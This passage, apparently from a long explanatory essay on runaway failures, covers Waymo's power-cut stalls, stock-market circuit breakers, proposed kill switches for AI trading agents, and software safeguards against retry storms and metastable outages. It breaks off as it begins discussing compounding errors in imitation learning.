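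If the company adds 200 cars but no staff, the number of moving cars stays at 400 and the number waiting rises to 600, because the team is already at its limit. If instead a software change lets each of the original 800 cars ask for confirmation only every ten minutes, 80 requests arrive each minute and the queue clears.

The number of stalled cars therefore can't exceed the size of the fleet, but the harm from delaying buses, ambulances and other drivers keeps growing until the power returns or someone clears the streets. This makes it a runaway failure by the definition used here, even though each car is standing still.

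Waymo's main technical response was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". Smart Cities Dive reported on January 5, 2026, that the company was rolling the change out across the fleet. The change should shorten the queue by reducing requests for human checks, but it also leaves fewer people in a position to notice if the software handles a certain kind of dark intersection badly. It also doesn't by itself limit how many cars can stall for other reasons.

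An automatic rule could set that limit. When the queue passed a certain length, the system would stop accepting new trips and send cars to legal parking spaces before they reached another dark signal. Waymo gave a similar order during the power cut, but only as the outage continued. The rule would work best early, while there were still clear streets and free spaces.

### Testing the whole fleet

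Records from normal operation can make a remote team look much larger than it needs to be. Suppose each of 800 cars needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others. On average 40 cars need help at once, and the number hardly ever exceeds 60. A team that can handle 60 might seem to have ample reserves for years, until a power cut makes hundreds of cars need help at once. Smaller power cuts are also a poor guide to how the team would cope with a large one, just as small surges were a poor guide for the overloaded server described earlier.

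An operator can test for this problem by simulating the whole fleet under one shared shock, with a realistic number of remote staff. The shock could be a citywide power cut, a faulty map update or the loss of the mobile network, which would cut the cars off from those staff. The simulation should measure how many cars stop, where, and how long the streets take to clear. It should also use the planned fleet size, because checks that suited Waymo's early fleet became a bottleneck as the fleet grew.

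Companies that run many AI agents could face the same queue if a shared service fails and all the agents pause for human approval at once. Each car or agent needs a default action for when no answer comes. A car might pull into the nearest legal space, and an agent might save its half-finished work in a form that someone can resume or undo.

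## Do trading halts stop a market from running away?

A stock market can run away because falling prices force some investors to sell, and their sales push prices down further. Investors who bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell when the lender demands more collateral. Others have standing orders to sell once a price drops to a certain level, and some funds sell by formula whenever prices fall.

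The best-known of these formulas, portfolio insurance, is designed to keep a fund's value above a floor. In one version, a fund with $100 and a floor of $80 has a cushion of $20. It holds three times the cushion, or $60, in shares and the rest in cash. If share prices fall 10%, the fund loses $6 and its cushion shrinks to $14. It may now hold only $42 of shares but has $54, so it must sell $12 worth. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) gives the general rule that a fund that holds m times its cushion and has e dollars in shares must sell (m − 1) × e times the fractional fall in price.

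Suppose any fall in prices forces sales that push prices down by a further k times that fall. An initial fall of 4% then grows to 8% if k is 0.5 and to 20% if k is 0.8, by the feedback arithmetic set out earlier. The value of k depends on how many buyers are waiting. When buyers withdraw, the same sale moves the price further, and k can exceed 1.

A trading halt gives investors outside this loop time to notice the low prices and place buy orders. It also gives brokers time to collect money they are owed and look for faulty programs. But forced sellers, like the fund in the example with its $12 of shares to sell, must still sell after a 15-minute halt, so the halt helps only if it brings in more buying than selling. If prices are falling because companies have become less valuable, there may be no loop to break, and the halt merely delays the new price.

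### The US rules

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 22.6%. Funds worth $60 billion to $90 billion were following portfolio insurance formulas, according to Kohli, and a handful of institutions did much of the selling. A presidential task force, the Brady Commission, then recommended circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause trading when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. US exchanges adopted them in 1988.

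Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, describe the first time a market-wide breaker stopped trading, on October 27, 1997. The Dow had fallen 350 points, or 4.54%, by 2:36 p.m., which triggered a 30-minute halt. When trading resumed, prices fell so quickly that they reached the next threshold, 550 points, within 24 minutes, and the market closed early. It stabilized the next day. Regulators later replaced the fixed number of points, which becomes a smaller percentage as an index rises, with percentage thresholds. The current ones apply to the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies:

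| Level | Fall from the previous day's close | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 15-minute halt, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 2 | 13% | Another 15-minute halt, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 3 | 20% | No more trading that day |

These thresholds do not cap the total loss, because they reset each morning to the previous day's closing price. Three days of 20% falls would wipe out almost half of the market's value without breaking any rule. Boeing's original limit on MCAS had the same weakness.

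Individual stocks have price bands under the Limit Up-Limit Down system, which regulators introduced after a crash in 2010. The exchanges average a stock's price over the previous five minutes and allow trades only within a set percentage of that average. For most of the day the limit is 5% for large companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands for very cheap shares. If a stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, its main exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes.

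The software checks each trade against the band before the trade goes through, so a single absurd order cannot move the price outside the band. But the band follows the average down, so it only limits how fast the price can move, and a stock can still lose most of its value in a day.

Pauses in single stocks can also interfere with one another. On August 24, 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds (baskets of investments that trade like shares). Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its contents by buying one and selling the other. That day, they had trouble doing this when they could not trade some of the contents or did not know their value.

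### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, the Dow lost roughly 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them within the next 20. The US regulators of stocks and futures, the SEC and the CFTC, examined the crash in a joint report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. It centers on one fund's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. (A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell at a later date for a price fixed now.)

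The fund's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then passed them rapidly back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Its designers had in effect treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but much of the volume came from traders trying to get rid of what they had just bought.

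At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds because the next orders could have set off a cascade of sales. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, but buyers had come back and absorbed its remaining sales.

This is the best-known success of a trading halt, and the timing strongly suggests that the pause helped. But it is only one case, and nobody can know whether buyers would have come back a few seconds later anyway. The pause also suited the problem, because the buyers were mostly computers that could respond within seconds and there was no bad news to justify such a fall.

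Shares kept trading, and some fell much further than the futures. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved too far. Each pause protected the firm that had set it, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers from some stocks. Sell orders then reached placeholder bids of a cent or less, which market makers had posted without expecting anyone to use them. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

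Switching off was a safe state for a single firm but not for the market, much as with Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco. The market-wide circuit breaker did not help because it then required a 10% fall, and after 2:30 p.m. even a fall that size would not have stopped trading. Market-wide rules also cannot do much for a firm whose own program is buying and selling at a loss, as Knight Capital's was in 2012.

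### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China's regulator introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016, after violent price swings the year before, and it lasted four trading days. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both thresholds on January 4, the first day of trading under the rule. Chen and colleagues found that it reached the second only seven minutes after the first halt. The index reached both thresholds again on January 7, and the whole trading day lasted 30 minutes, including the halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

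The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six between the first two in the United States. Once the first halt had ended, anyone who wanted to sell that day knew that another small fall would stop trading until the next morning, which gave them a reason to sell at once. But the breaker cannot explain the whole decline. Investors were also worried about China's currency and about the end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. The Shanghai market fell more than 6% on January 26, when no breaker was in place.

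The US breaker had its first serious test under the percentage rules in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, and each fall triggered a 15-minute halt:

| Date | Time of halt | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the halts in a report completed in March 2021. It concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm, and it recommended keeping the thresholds and the 15-minute halt unchanged. The exchanges were judging their own rule, but their conclusion has some support, because the index never reached the 13% threshold and nothing like China's second halt followed.

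The halts slowed the fall and gave investors time to think, but they did not end the decline. On three of the four days, the index closed lower than it had been when trading stopped. On March 16 it was down 7% within about a second of opening, so most of that drop reflected news and trading from before the market opened. Share prices reached their low on March 23, the day the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, promised to buy as many government bonds as needed, so the recovery came with help from outside the market.

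### The magnet effect

The prospect of a halt can draw prices toward the threshold that triggers it, which economists call a magnet effect. The usual explanation is that traders rush to sell before they lose the chance. Chen and colleagues show that the effect can also arise in a simple model where nobody panics.

The model has two groups of investors who disagree about what a stock will eventually pay. The optimists borrow money to hold more of it. Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. A circuit breaker closes the market when the price has fallen by a set percentage. The optimists cannot adjust their holdings during the closure and might end up unable to repay their loans, so they refuse to enter it holding shares bought with borrowed money. The pessimists have to buy the shares the optimists give up, so the price must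 drop to whatever the pessimists will pay.

As a rough example, suppose the stock is worth $100 to the optimists and $90 to the pessimists. If each group has half the wealth, the price is $95 without a breaker and $90 when trading halts. If the pessimists have only a tenth of the wealth, the price is $99 without a breaker but still $90 when trading halts. The breaker therefore lowers the price by $9 when the pessimists hold little of the wealth, compared with $5 when they hold half.

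Optimists anticipate a halt and cut their borrowing early, which lowers the price and makes it more volatile before any halt occurs. The circuit breaker barely changes the chance of reaching the threshold when the price is far from it. The effect grows as the price gets closer, then disappears just before the threshold, when a halt is almost certain either way.

In the model, a tighter threshold makes extremely large daily price swings rarer and medium-sized ones more common. A regulator who worries mainly about the worst days might accept that tradeoff. Chen and colleagues also warn that, because of the magnet effect, a regulator who picks a threshold from prices recorded before the breaker existed will underestimate how often it will trigger. The same problem can affect any limit that changes the behavior it measures.

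The 2024 *Journal of Finance* version compares the model with trading in S&P 500 futures. As prices neared the threshold, volatility and trading activity rose and returns became more skewed toward large losses, as the model predicts. But prices come near the threshold only on days that are already turbulent, so some of the extra volatility might have appeared without a breaker.

The two versions differ on whether halts leave investors worse off. In the 2017 draft, a halt always does harm because it prevents investors from sharing risk, as when a pension fund wants to pass risk to someone more willing to bear it. The 2024 paper also allows for investors who trade on mistaken beliefs. A halt can save them from losing money on bad bets, so its overall effect on welfare can be positive or negative, depending on whether risk sharing or mistaken beliefs matter more as a motive for trading.

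An exchange could weaken the magnet effect by basing halts on volatility instead of the size of the fall. With a fixed price threshold, every trader knows the price at which trading will stop. A volatility trigger could allow an orderly 7% decline over a day but still halt trading after a 3% plunge in one minute. The five-second futures pause in 2010 was closer to this type because it responded to a sudden cascade, not the day's total loss. Traders could still learn to anticipate a volatility trigger, and a rush to sell would raise volatility and bring the halt sooner.

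### South Korea in 2026

South Korea, which uses two kinds of trading halt, has had far more halts this year than most countries. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) explains the milder kind, called a sidecar, which dates from 1996. It applies to program trading, in which computers buy or sell many shares at once, often to profit from a gap between the price of index futures and the price of the shares. If futures fall first, the programs buy the cheap futures and sell the shares, which spreads the fall to the stock market.

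The sidecar interrupts that link. When futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of large Korean companies, move at least 5% and stay there for a minute, the Korea Exchange suspends program orders in the same direction for five minutes. Ordinary orders and futures trading continue. On the smaller Kosdaq market, the futures have to move 6% and the index 3%.

The stronger measure is a circuit breaker that stops all trading for 20 minutes once the main KOSPI index has stayed at least 8% below its previous close for one minute. 황 (2026) reports in *8%대 급락에 코스피 서킷브레이커…사이드카도 잇단 발동* that the exchange used it at 2:33 p.m. on June 23.

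By July 30, the exchange had counted 43 sidecars on the KOSPI and 29 on the Kosdaq in 2026. The KOSPI had 26 during the financial crisis of 2008. Edaily's *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다* (2026) reported that the KOSPI total had reached 62 by November 25, more than the 60 in the previous 24 years combined. At least one more followed on December 4, when the KOSPI opened almost 2% higher and then plunged. Edaily's *코스피·코스닥 동반 매도 사이드카…5~6%대 급락 중* (2026) reported sidecars on both markets that day. Press counts of the full 20-minute halts conflict, so the sidecar totals are the better record of the year.

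Many of these moves had an obvious cause. The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026) describes one, a sharp rise on October 28 after the chipmaker SK hynix announced record revenue. The newspaper's *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports that the exchange suspended program selling two days later, after shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell more than 12%. Investors were changing their minds about what AI companies were worth, and a five-minute pause in program trading could not settle that.

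Critics quoted by Lee argue that the sidecar no longer works. On July 28 and 29, it suspended program selling early in the day, but prices kept falling until a market-wide halt. The critics say that unfilled orders pile up during the five-minute suspension and flood in afterward, and that investors rush to trade as prices approach the threshold, which is the magnet effect. Shin Se-don, an emeritus professor of economics at Sookmyung Women's University, replied that the market had overheated and a correction was inevitable. Shin added that nobody had complained while prices were rising abnormally.

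Both sides could be right. The sidecar is meant to keep trouble in the futures market from spilling into shares, and it may have done that even if prices kept falling because ordinary investors were selling. But its defenders cannot show that it worked without knowing how far prices would have fallen otherwise. Researchers could test this by comparing days when futures stayed beyond 5% for just over a minute with days when they stayed there for just under a minute, since the two groups should be much alike apart from the suspension. Traders would have expected a possible sidecar on all of those days, so the comparison would measure the effect of the pause but not the magnet effect.

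A simpler explanation for the number of sidecars is that the threshold stayed the same while the market became more volatile. If daily moves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5%, a move of 5% or more happens about once in four or five years. If the standard deviation is 4%, it happens about once a week. Real prices have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, but a fixed threshold still triggers more often as volatility rises. Traders learn very little from an emergency measure that triggers every week, and they start to plan around it.

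Other markets have moved away from this design. The United States introduced sidecars in 1988 and dropped them in 1999, after the SEC found that halts could interfere with price setting. In Hong Kong, if an order would move a major stock too far from its price five minutes earlier, the stock trades within a fixed price band for five minutes. This lets buyers and sellers keep trading while limiting the damage an erroneous order can do.

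### Halts for AI traders

Korea's sidecar stops one type of automated order while people keep trading, and regulators are now considering something similar for AI. In *Agents of change*, a June speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of limits that would slow or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Breeden compared them to circuit breakers and kill switches, and described them as an option to explore, not a plan. By the end of September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

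Breeden worried that AI agents might respond in the same way to the same events and make a bad day in the markets worse. For now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in an October survey of financial firms by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy.

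Existing price-based halts would apply to a crash caused by AI just as they do to any other. To halt only AI trading, an exchange would have to know which orders came from AI agents, and perhaps from which model. Such a halt could also do harm, because if agents had become important buyers, switching them all off in a falling market would repeat what happened to single stocks in the Flash Crash. The economist Adrian (2026) warned that circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective in private or fragmented markets, where AI could speed up trading.

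Kohli's October 2026 simulation tests what might make such agents sell together. AI advisers use a few shared models to manage money for many clients, and follow automatic safety rules, such as halving a client's investments after a loss of more than 15%. The advisers' opinions were so alike that they amounted to about two independent investors, however many clients they served. Yet spreading clients across more AI companies hardly changed the worst market-wide falls. Those falls came mainly from the safety rules, which made many accounts sell at once.

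The simulated market already had a 7% daily halt, but Kohli measured losses over five days, and a daily halt does not limit those. Three changes together cut the worst falls by 63% at no measurable cost to clients: giving accounts different safety thresholds, spreading their sales over several days, and adding a breaker on the agents' participation in trading. The first two act directly on the feedback, so they take effect before any halt is needed.

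These results come from one independent researcher, and they depend on how the simulated agents form opinions. The agents are equations, and when they share an opinion, they mostly move money from one stock to another. If real AI models all decided to leave the stock market on the same day, using many different models might matter much more than Kohli found.

A project by central banks could help to settle this, because it uses actual language models. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is running it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The banks want to learn what makes the models' decisions more alike or less so, and Breeden suggested also using the work to explore market-wide limits. The project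 was still under way in late November 2026 and had published no results.

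## How does ordinary software keep one error from multiplying?

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its software flooded the US stock market with unwanted orders for 45 minutes. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares that year. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the regulator's order against the firm, traces the failure to one server that a technician had missed during an update.

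Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once turned on a feature called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg, but a technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When flagged orders arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept trading after each customer's order was complete. Knight made more than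 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Knight's systems began warning staff at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. They sent 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the software sending the orders. Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If those positions grew at a steady pace, they passed the limit in less than a second. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

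While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers still held the old code, so flagged orders now started Power Peg there too.

### Checks before an order leaves

The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent such losses. Its *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. Their software must block orders that would take a customer, or the whole firm, above a preset credit or capital limit. It must also block orders that exceed sensible limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. Brokers also need controls for other regulatory requirements, and the chief executive must certify the system every year.

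A check on the size of each order would not have stopped Knight's router, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it could have stopped it by revealing the duplicates. A limit on the firm's total exposure would have stopped it even if nobody had thought of duplicates.

Such a limit has to count orders the exchange has not yet filled. Knight's position limits left these out. Software that counts only completed trades could send $50 million of orders before the first confirmation came back, and a $2 million limit would not block any of them.

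Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that it complied with the rule. In that review, it mostly listed existing controls and confirmed they worked as intended, and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from leftover test data, and Knight fixed only that system. The firm later paid $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

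### Retry storms

Much software repeats requests on purpose, unlike Knight's router, which repeated orders by mistake. When a call to another program fails, the calling program usually tries again, because many faults last only a moment.

Suppose a request passes through four layers of software on its way to a database, and each layer makes up to three attempts. If the database is down, the bottom layer calls it three times and reports a failure. The layer above then tries again, which causes three more calls, and so on up to the top. One request becomes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 calls. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, gives an example with five layers, where one request becomes 243 calls.

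Retries add little load until most calls are failing. If each call fails with probability p, independently of the others, the system makes another call only when all the previous ones have failed, up to a total of 81. The average number of calls per request is therefore 1 + p + p² + … + p⁸⁰, or (1 − p⁸¹)/(1 − p). This is the feedback sum from the first section with k = p, cut off after 81 rounds.

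| Share of calls that fail | Average calls per request, four layers retrying | Average calls per request, one layer retrying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 56 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 81 | 3 |

At a 10% failure rate, three attempts in a single layer leave only one request in 1,000 unanswered. Retries in the other three layers add almost nothing on an ordinary day, but they multiply the load by 27 when the database is down. If overload is causing the failures, the extra calls raise the failure rate, which leads to more retries.

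The Amazon Builders' Library recommends retrying in only one layer, but a retry near the top repeats work the lower layers had already finished.

A retry can also repeat an action that succeeded. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, trying again may charge the customer twice. Engineers avoid this by making the operation idempotent, so repeating it has no further effect. For example, the client can attach a unique number to each payment, and the server ignores any payment whose number it has already processed.

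### Fewer retries, and fewer at once

Exponential backoff makes a client wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, four and eight. A client that would have called every second makes six calls in the first minute instead of 60. But backoff only delays retries. If 1,000 new requests arrive every second and each is eventually tried three times, the database still receives 3,000 calls a second during a long outage. Amazon therefore also limits the number of attempts.

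Clients that only back off can still return together. If 1,000 clients fail at once and all wait four seconds, the server then receives 1,000 calls at the same moment. Adding a random delay, called jitter, can spread those calls over the four seconds, at about 250 a second. For scheduled jobs, Amazon's engineers instead give each machine a fixed offset, so any overload recurs in a pattern they can recognize.

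A retry budget limits retries across many requests. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in Google's handbook for running large services, gives the example of allowing one program 60 retries a minute, after which it stops retrying failed requests. Conference slides published by USENIX (2018) suggest limiting retries to 10% of outgoing requests. One layer can then increase its traffic by at most about 11%, and four layers together by about 52%, instead of multiplying it by 81. A 52% increase could still overload a database that normally runs at 90% of its capacity.

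Clients outside a company's control may ignore all these limits, so servers need their own protection. One protection is load shedding, which means refusing some requests to keep serving the rest. Without it, a server that can answer 1,000 requests a second but receives 1,500 may accept them all and answer most too late to be useful.

Refusing a request also takes work. Google's *Handling Overload* notes that refusing a simple lookup in memory takes almost as much work as answering it. Suppose a refusal takes a fifth as much work as an answer, and a server can answer 1,000 requests when it refuses none. It can then answer 875 of 1,500 requests, but only 500 of 3,000, and at 5,000 it can only refuse. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* therefore advises dropping the excess requests before they reach the overloaded system.

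### The software circuit breaker

A software circuit breaker stops one program from calling another that keeps failing. Unlike a market-wide trading halt, it cuts a single connection. Its states take their names from electrical circuits, in which current flows when the circuit is closed:

1. **Closed.** Calls go through as usual, and the breaker counts failures. If, say, half of the last 100 calls failed, it opens.
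2. **Open.** The breaker refuses every call immediately, without contacting the failing service. The calling program shows an error or uses a substitute, such as a saved copy of yesterday's data. A timer runs for perhaps 30 seconds.
3. **Half-open.** The breaker lets a few calls through, perhaps five. If they succeed, it closes. If any of them fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

The trial calls limit the harm if the service has not recovered. At 1,000 calls a second, five failures every 30 seconds are barely noticeable. Sending all the traffic at once could crash a server that is just restarting. A restarted server is often slower than usual because its cache, a store of recent answers, is empty.

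A service that handles five calls successfully may still fail at 1,000 a second. Google recommends raising the load slowly after a restart so that the cache can fill. A circuit breaker could do the same by letting through 1% of calls, then 10%, before closing fully.

A breaker can also make a partial failure worse. If a database spreads customers' records across ten machines and one fails, about 10% of calls fail. A breaker set to open at 5% would then cut off all customers. Amazon Builders' Library adds that breakers are hard to test and can make recovery much slower, because they switch a system between modes of behavior. Amazon's engineers found that they could reduce this risk by limiting retries inside each client. Each retry uses a token, and once the tokens run out, the client can retry only at a fixed rate. First attempts still go through, so the client can detect recovery without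 a special test, but the server still has to handle those attempts.

### When an overload outlasts its cause

The server in the first section had a queue that kept growing after demand returned to normal. This is called a metastable failure. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named the pattern and gave it a common framework in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. They regard the feedback loop as the root cause, because many different triggers can start it. Fixing only one trigger leaves the system vulnerable to the others.

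*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a loss of capacity, rather than a surge in demand, triggers the failure. A system can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Something cuts its capacity to 600, and retries raise the load to 1,400. When capacity returns to 1,000, the load stays at 1,400 unless someone reduces it or stops the retries.

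Once servers start crashing, operators may have to cut the load far below what the service normally handles. Google describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and begins to collapse at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are healthy at that point, the load has to drop to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. They counted at least four among the 15 major outages that the cloud company Amazon Web Services had over a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers ended more than half with load shedding. Many of the reports lacked detail, so the researchers had to use judgment to classify the failures. Overloads that end quickly rarely lead to a public report, so the sample probably overstates how long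 such failures usually last.

Companies could avoid the problem by keeping enough spare capacity, but this is expensive. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the system serve 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. To handle that load safely without the cache, a company would need ten databases instead of one. In *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, Charapko (2024) argues that staying out of the vulnerable range is sometimes impossible and otherwise requires expensive excess capacity.

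Brooker (2021), in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, warns that a team watching its daily error rate will see retries lower it and may add more. The same retries can turn a small outage into a large one, but the team won't see this in the daily figures until it has happened.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

An AWS outage in Northern Virginia began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address directory. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, three independent copies of a program keep DynamoDB's addresses up to date, so the updates can continue if one copy fails.

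At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, a copy that was running unusually slowly replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Before it started, it had checked that its set was newer than the one in use, but that was no longer true by the time it made the change. Another copy then deleted the old set in a routine cleanup, leaving DynamoDB with no address. The copies could not repair the record, and engineers restored it by hand at 2:25 a.m.

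That ended the original fault after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual computers, did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m. EC2's control software has to check in with each physical server every few minutes to keep a lease on it. Those checks depend on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many leases that attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

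AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and does not use the word "metastable". But *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), co-written by AWS researchers, defines a metastable failure as a congestive collapse that sustains itself. These events fit that definition.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were restored by 5:28 a.m. The backlog then moved to the software that connects new virtual computers to the network, which did not return to normal until 10:36 a.m. Virtual computers already running before the outage stayed healthy, so at EC2 the failure mainly affected customers who needed to start new ones.

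AWS has since promised to test this recovery at scale and to limit incoming work automatically as queues grow. Testing matters because emergency measures rely on software that almost never runs, and such software is often broken. Google suggests regularly running a few servers close to overload to keep these measures working.

### Staged rollout

A staged rollout sends a change to a few machines first, and to more only after those have worked properly for a while. The security company CrowdStrike did not stage the rollout of a faulty configuration file that it sent to Windows computers on July 19, 2024. Computers that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had affected 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate.

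Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. A faster response would have helped only by reducing the number of machines affected.

Before the outage, CrowdStrike was already releasing new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to receive them later. It sent configuration files to everyone at once because they carried information about new attacks. After the outage, the company began releasing these files in stages too.

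If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 0.1% of those 8.5 million machines and waited, about 8,500 would have crashed. To limit the crashes to that number, the rollout must stay at 0.1% until the first machines report that they are working. A rollout that continues unless someone objects only slows the damage, and it might miss a severe fault because a crashed computer cannot report an error. Treating silence as a failure works like Westinghouse's brake, which stops the train when air pressure is lost.

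Small stages can miss rare faults. A fault that crashes one machine in 10,000 would probably cause at most one crash among the first 8,500 machines, and nobody would notice. It would cause about 850 crashes among all 8.5 million. The first stage is more likely to catch common faults, so the ones that escape it tend to affect a smaller share of machines.

A staged rollout also can't expose errors in code that has not yet run. Knight installed its new code in stages, starting on July 27, but the flagged orders that set off Power Peg did not arrive until August 1. By then every server was handling live orders. Knight could have sent the first flagged orders to one server and compared its output with its input before using the others.

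### Acting without a diagnosis

None of the main protections in this table requires anyone to work out what has gone wrong:

| Protection | What it responds to | Cost in normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on total exposure | A running total of trades and open orders | Blocks some large but legitimate trades |
| Backoff with random delay | A failed call | Slower recovery from momentary faults |
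| Retry budget | The number or share of retries | Some requests fail that another attempt would have saved |
| Load shedding | Queue length or processor use | Turns away users in surges the server might have survived |
| Circuit breaker | The share of calls that fail | Can cut off a service that partly works, and needs regular testing |
| Staged rollout | Reports from updated machines | Urgent fixes reach most machines later |

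Undoing a recent change depends on a diagnosis. It is often a sensible first guess, and Google recommends considering it during a cascading failure, but at Knight it spread the fault to seven more servers. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the losses from growing, whichever server was at fault. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

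Automatic repairs can also be based on a wrong diagnosis. During the AWS outage, load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, checked whether those servers were healthy. Some healthy servers failed the check because their network connections were not ready yet, so the software took working capacity out of service. Engineers switched off this automatic response at 9:36 a.m., which brought the capacity back. AWS then said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove, to reduce the damage a mistaken repair can cause.

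## Does a system trained by imitation recover from its own mistakes?

Many robots and driving systems learn what to do by copying people, unlike retries and circuit breakers, whose rules engineers write by hand. In the simplest method, behavior cloning, an expert performs a task many times while a computer records what the expert sees and does at each step. A model then learns to predict the expert's action from the situation. Researchers call this learned rule for choosing actions a policy.

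Training by imitation treats driving like labeling photographs, where a mistake on one photograph doesn't affect which one comes next. But when a model drives, each action changes the situation it faces next. Suppose a model learns from hours of careful driving down the middle of a lane, then steers slightly too far to the right. The car is now closer to the edge than it ever was in the recordings, so the model has no example of how to get back. It is more likely to steer badly there, which takes the car even further from the situations in the recordings. This is a compounding error, meaning one that makes later errors more likely or more serious.

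### How the cost grows with length

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the total loss from an imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the argument.

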